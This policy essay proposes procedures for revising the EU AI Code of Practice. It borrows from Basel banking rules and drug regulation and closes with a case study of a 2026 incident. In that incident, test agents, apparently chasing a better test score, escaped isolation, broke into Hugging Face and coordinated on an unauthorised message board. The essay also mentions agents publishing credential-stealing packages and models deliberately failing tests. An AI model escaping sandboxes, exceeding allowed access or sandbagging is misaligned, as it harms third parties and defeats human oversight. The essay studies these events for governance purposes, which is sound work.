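The AI Office should review each annex every six months and the main text every two years, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The Basel Committee has a similar arrangement for its method of identifying the most important banks. Casper and colleagues suggest quarterly or half-yearly updates for compute thresholds, and the choice between the two depends on how much change the authority will tolerate between reviews. If *d* is the doubling time of some measure of ability and *k* is the largest growth factor it will accept, then

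review interval = *d* × log₂ *k*.

If growth between reviews is limited to threefold, or 1.58 doublings, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives an interval of 5.7 months. Quarterly reviews would keep growth to a factor of 1.8.

Half-yearly reviews could overwhelm a small office. One annex for each of the Code's four main risks would mean eight reviews a year, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that detailed accounting standards burden companies and give regulators sensitive information. But most reviews should be short, because each would check whether the previous review's tests still separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and developers' own results would often show this.

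Frequent changes do more harm than frequent reviews. A company planning a long training run needs to know whether the rules will cover the model. The Basel Committee reopened its cryptoasset standard around the due date, which taught members to wait before implementing its rules. Many reviews should therefore end without a change, and a new compute threshold should apply only to training runs that start after it is announced.

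### A trigger modelled on Basel's countercyclical buffer

A calendar can't tell a quiet half-year from a frantic one. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a trigger that responds to the speed of the whole sector, modelled on Basel III's countercyclical capital buffer. Banks lend freely in a boom and take the losses together afterwards, so the buffer makes them build up extra capital during the boom. National authorities compare the ratio of credit to gross domestic product (GDP) with its long-run trend. Under the Basel Committee's guide, the buffer is zero while the ratio is less than 2 percentage points above the trend, and reaches its maximum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. In between,

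buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%, or $6.25 billion for a bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets. The authority can depart from the guide but must explain its decision publicly. When the boom ends, it releases the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

Mehta's equivalent of the credit gap is a Capability Surge Index. It starts from a score for each model:

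score = effective training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level seen in the sector. The index tracks how fast the total grows across the most important laboratories, any dangerous-capability thresholds that models have crossed, and the trend in agent benchmark scores. If the index rose quickly, a public coordinator would have to decide whether to require stronger safeguards, such as more independent audits or slower deployment, and give reasons for the decision. Safeguards would relax when growth slowed. Mehta argues that rules which visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

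The score has a flaw for this purpose, because its autonomy scale moves with the frontier. If the leading model's compute doubles in a year and its agents also become far more autonomous, it still scores 1 for autonomy, so its total only doubles. The benchmarks would have to capture the rest of the increase, and benchmarks become less informative over time. Reach is also a problem, because an isolated model scores close to zero, apart from a small minimum that Mehta adds for capable models. The coordinator updates the score when the model's reach changes, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated, and they extended their own reach.

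The larger difficulty is that credit booms end, but models keep their abilities when progress slows. A model that could take over a company network in March can still do it in September, even if nobody has released a better one since. Relaxing safeguards in a quiet period would therefore be a mistake unless defences had improved.

The trigger would work better if it set how often reviews happen and did not change the safeguards. With the same limit of threefold growth, a doubling time of seven months would mean a review every 11 months, and a doubling time of two months would mean one about every three months. Developers would get some relief when growth is slow, and the safeguards would stay in place. Basel's public explanation is also worth copying, since it stops an authority from quietly ignoring its own indicator.

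### Reviews after events

Some events should start a review at once, such as a serious incident, a warning from the Scientific Panel, or several developers abandoning the same test. The AI Office would then have 30 days to publish its decision on whether to change an annex, with its reasons. Similarly, European regulators opened a review within weeks of the discovery of nitrosamines in blood pressure medicines.

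Event triggers could tie revisions of the Code to news coverage, and they give companies a reason not to report incidents if every report might lead to a new rule. The duty to decide within 30 days limits the first danger, because the AI Office can dismiss a false alarm in a one-page decision. The second is harder to limit. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report an incident get protection from sanctions. It also offers a softer version, in which the AI Office treats a company that reports all its incidents as acting in good faith. The softer version suits the Code better, because full protection would also cover a company that had ignored a danger it had known about for months.

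The quality of reports also depends on the company's own records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically log agent misbehavior, and that independent researchers investigate the most serious cases or at least review the investigation. A reviewer could then ask why the agents misbehaved, as well as what they did.

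### Interim rules and changes of test

If the 30-day decision finds a serious gap, the AI Office should be able to issue an interim annex after a brief consultation, say ten days. The annex would expire after six months but could be extended once for published reasons. The Basel Committee's interim rule for clearing houses had no such limit and stayed in force for four years. The end date would apply only to the method the annex prescribes, and the duty behind it would continue.

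A hurried rule can make things worse. Developers have to switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure its full hacking ability, and if an interim rule made such tests too expensive, they would run fewer of them and learn less about their models. Interim annexes should therefore cover test conditions, such as isolation and monitoring, and let developers decide how intensively to test the model. The six-month limit is needed mainly because some of these annexes will still be wrong.

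Before dropping a test, a developer or the AI Office should run the old and new versions on the same recent models, much as ICH did with its rat study. The comparison can be worthwhile even if the old test is already broken, because it does not require anyone to keep trusting that test. The AI Office could immediately stop accepting the old test's results as grounds for lighter safeguards and use them only to set the new test's threshold. Some of those results also remain informative. If models have learned to recognise a hacking test and fail it on purpose, a high score still shows that a model has the skill, even though a low score means nothing.

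### A record of requests and a check on adoption

For every change to a draft, the drafters should publish who asked for it, when, and whether it makes the rule looser or stricter. The Basel Committee publishes the comment letters it receives, but readers have to work out which letter led to which change. Standards bodies disclose less. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes a standard or helps to write it. One person they interviewed said large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. A public record would not correct that imbalance, but it would let a journalist see when every request to weaken a clause came from the companies it covers.

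Companies would respond to a public record by making their requests over the phone, or through a friendly government. The drafters should therefore have to record the origin of each change, even if it came up in a conversation. If a ministry passed on a company's wishes as its own, the record would name the ministry but not the company. Some requests contain trade secrets, or describe weaknesses in a test that an attacker could use. The drafters could withhold those details and still publish the requester's name, the date and the direction of the change.

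The AI Office should also check whether developers have put each change into practice. It could publish a table of which signatories have applied a new annex and send outside evaluators to examine a sample. This would be a smaller version of the Basel Committee's dashboard and peer reviews. But Basel's reviewers are fellow supervisors, and the nearest equivalent here would be competing developers, who would see each other's confidential information. Public institutes and independent evaluators would have to do the reviews instead, and there are few of them.

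But a few people can answer a narrow question. In August 2026, for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. That was enough to produce an independent account of how the company's agents had behaved in a complicated incident. Checking whether a company has adopted a new test should take less work.

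### Different evidence for loosening and tightening

The AI Office should need only credible evidence of a problem to tighten an annex. Anyone who wants to loosen one should have to show that the safeguard is unnecessary, and an outside evaluator with access to the evidence should confirm this before the change takes effect. ICH applied a similar standard before it let companies skip the rat study.

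The argument for treating the two differently rests on how losses grow. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that when a harm spreads through connected systems, the losses from delay often multiply, whereas those from acting early are often "linear and additive". Closing a border, for example, does far more good before an epidemic crosses it than after, even though officials know less beforehand. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to change AI safety standards based on interim red-teaming results, the early findings of people who try to make a model misbehave.

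Suppose that a flaw in widely used AI agents would cause $1 million of damage in the first month, and that the damage would double every month. Over six months it would come to

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = $63 million.

A safeguard that prevents all of this costs $2 million a month, or $12 million in total, so it is worth having if the probability that the flaw is real exceeds 12 ÷ 63, or 19%. The authority should therefore tighten the rule when it thinks the chance is 1 in 4, even though the flaw probably does not exist. The same comparison of costs sets a higher standard of proof for removing the safeguard, which the authority should do only when it is more than 81% sure that nobody needs it.

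By the same sum, the argument fails if the damage stays at $1 million a month. The total would then be $6 million, and the safeguard would be a waste of money even if the flaw certainly existed. Critics of the precautionary principle, which supports acting before there is conclusive proof of harm, say that it ignores what society gives up by doing so. They are right about harms that stay small and local. Kolt and colleagues accept that much depends on how closely AI systems are connected to other systems. The stricter standard for loosening rules should therefore apply to the Code's four main risks and not to its paperwork requirements.

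Another reason is that developers hold most of the evidence. If the AI Office had to prove that a safeguard was still necessary, a developer could win by withholding its data. Requiring the developer to prove that the safeguard is no longer necessary gives it a reason to publish the data. Requests to loosen rules will also have support, since the European financial groups that lobbied on Basel III nearly always wanted looser rules.

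Over ten years, however, this standard could become a ratchet, with each incident adding a duty that nobody can remove. Safeguards can also cause harm, as when a strict limit on impurities threatened the supply of losartan. Any harm a safeguard causes therefore has to count as evidence for loosening it. The AI Office should also have to answer requests to loosen a safeguard within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days. Temporary relaxations should remain possible, with a set date when the stricter rule returns.

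Basel's countercyclical buffer works the other way round. Authorities normally give banks up to a year's notice before raising the buffer but can release it immediately. Immediate release makes sense because banks that can use their capital in a crisis are less likely to cut off lending. It is hard to think of an AI emergency in which dropping safeguards for everyone would protect the public. The closest case is a model that defenders urgently need, but a developer can give it to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, without loosening the general rule.

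It is not always obvious whether a change loosens a rule. A simple test would be to apply the old and new texts to the latest few models. If any model would lose a safeguard under the new text, the change counts as loosening. Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its AI research threshold would probably have counted as loosening.

### Where the comparison breaks

Basel's rules cover thousands of banks, but very few companies build frontier models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the share of deployments that depend on just three model providers at over 80%. Having so few companies makes the adoption check and parallel running easier, but it also makes each company's refusal to sign more damaging and means that a fault in one provider's model can reach most users at once.

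Banks and their supervisors also agree on what they are measuring. Capital is in dollars, and auditors can check it against a balance sheet. Mehta accepts that nothing similar exists for AI, and takes seriously the objection that scores built from estimates could look as rigorous as banking measures without the conditions that make those measures work. This is the main reason the procedure here relies on running tests side by side on the same models instead of setting a single ratio for everyone to meet. It leaves more room for argument, because two experts can look at the same comparison and disagree about where the new threshold belongs.

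The speed of change matters as much. Trout and colleagues expect insurers' usual models, which are based on past losses, to always lag behind AI agents. A code that waits for loss data will lag too, and the losses would have to happen before it could be revised. The AI Office has months, whereas Basel's supervisors could take years to study a credit cycle.

Public bodies also have less expertise in frontier AI than in banking or medicines. Supervisors who examine banks write the Basel standards, and regulators who review companies' trial data help write ICH guidelines. The AI Office is newer and much smaller, and the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap, but they depend on those companies for access to the models.

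Finally, a company cannot sell a medicine until a regulator approves it, so doubt about the evidence delays the product and the company has a strong reason to resolve it. An AI developer can generally release a model once it has satisfied its own process, so doubt need not delay the release. The burden of proof proposed here is therefore weaker than the one in medicine. A company that fails to justify lighter safeguards might use them anyway, and the AI Office would have to respond afterwards with information requests, fines or an order to withdraw the model. Mehta adds that AI has no equivalent of a central bank, which can lend to banks when their buffers fail. Requiring approval before release would strengthen the procedure a great deal, but it would need new legislation.

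### The Hugging Face break-in on a timetable

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents built on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

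Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The table counts from that day and assumes the procedure was already in force.

| Element | 5 days (21 July 2026) | 30 days (15 August 2026) | 6 months (16 January 2027) | 2 years (16 July 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles and annexes | Existing duties apply | AI Office picks the annex to change | Draft of a permanent annex | Main text revised |
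| Calendar and triggers | OpenAI's report starts a review | Published decision, with reasons | Half-yearly review | Fourth half-yearly review |
| Interim rule | Warning to other signatories | Interim annex on hacking tests, to end on 15 February 2027 | Replacement nearly ready | None left from 2026 |
| Parallel running | OpenAI keeps the models and logs | Old and new isolation checks run side by side | Comparison published | Old checks dropped |
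| Record of requests | File opened | Requests about the interim annex listed | Requests about the draft listed | Requests about the main text listed |
| Adoption check | None yet | Signatories explain how they will comply | Outside evaluators examine a sample | Findings used in the review |
| Burden of proof | No loosening of safeguards for such tests | Credible evidence is enough to tighten | Loosening needs the comparison | Unneeded safeguards removed |
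| What happened | OpenAI said that its agents were responsible | Commission in talks with OpenAI; Code unchanged | By early December, several rounds of questions; Code unchanged | Not yet known |

OpenAI made a public statement on the fifth day and also told the AI Office about the incident. It is much less clear that the law required it to. Bastians and Herbosch explain that the AI Act defines a serious incident with finished AI systems in mind, and that the definition seems to cover damage to "property" only in the sense of physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. The more capable model was also never on the market, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July.

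US state law was no clearer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident by the same four categories. Three of them require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which people can judge only after an investigation.

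An event trigger should therefore depend on something a company can observe. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, has recommended that California require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not any harm results. It also wants state officials to be able to add categories by regulation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar US federal bill, under which three of the four triggers require no harm and companies have 72 hours to report.

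A trigger like this might have worked before July. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded the public package registry of the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. If it had done so by the end of May, a decision would have been due by the end of June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, the trigger might have failed. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. The earlier events OpenAI lists include agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. An office with fewer staff and less information could easily have missed the pattern too.

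By day 30 the facts were still coming in. At the end of July, OpenAI had said that its agents had also breached other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*). On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), and two days later the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Because the detailed reports came out only on 26 August, an interim annex on 15 August would have rested on incomplete evidence and should have been short. For any hacking test with safeguards switched off, it might have required live monitoring of the agents, a person with the authority to stop them, and a check of the test's isolation by someone outside the testing team.

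A fair objection to this procedure is that OpenAI made changes of this kind on its own within weeks. But its new rules bind only OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed a similar incident, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) mentions one involving Meta's models. An interim annex would have set the same minimum requirements for every signatory at once, including companies that had not yet had an incident.

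By early December, before the six-month mark, the AI Office had already gathered much of the material for a review. It sent information requests to more than 30 companies in late August. It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own account also left gaps. Under a revision procedure, the answers would go into a draft annex by January, open to outside comment, as well as into an investigation of individual companies.

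The most urgent correction would be to the threat model. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, written for a different part of the AI Act, for concentrating on single agents and single failures. Hundreds of agents cooperated in July. Testing agents one at a time would reveal little about such cooperation, so the annex should require developers to test groups of agents as well.

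An annex could not settle whether the AI Act covers a model that never reaches the market. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether to update the Act's exemption for research, testing and development. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear how that applies to a model that leaves a supposedly closed test by itself. Only the EU's legislators can change the exemption. The 2026 amendments to the Act took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission proposed a new amendment alongside the January review and it moved as quickly, it would become law in September 2027, well before the two-year mark.
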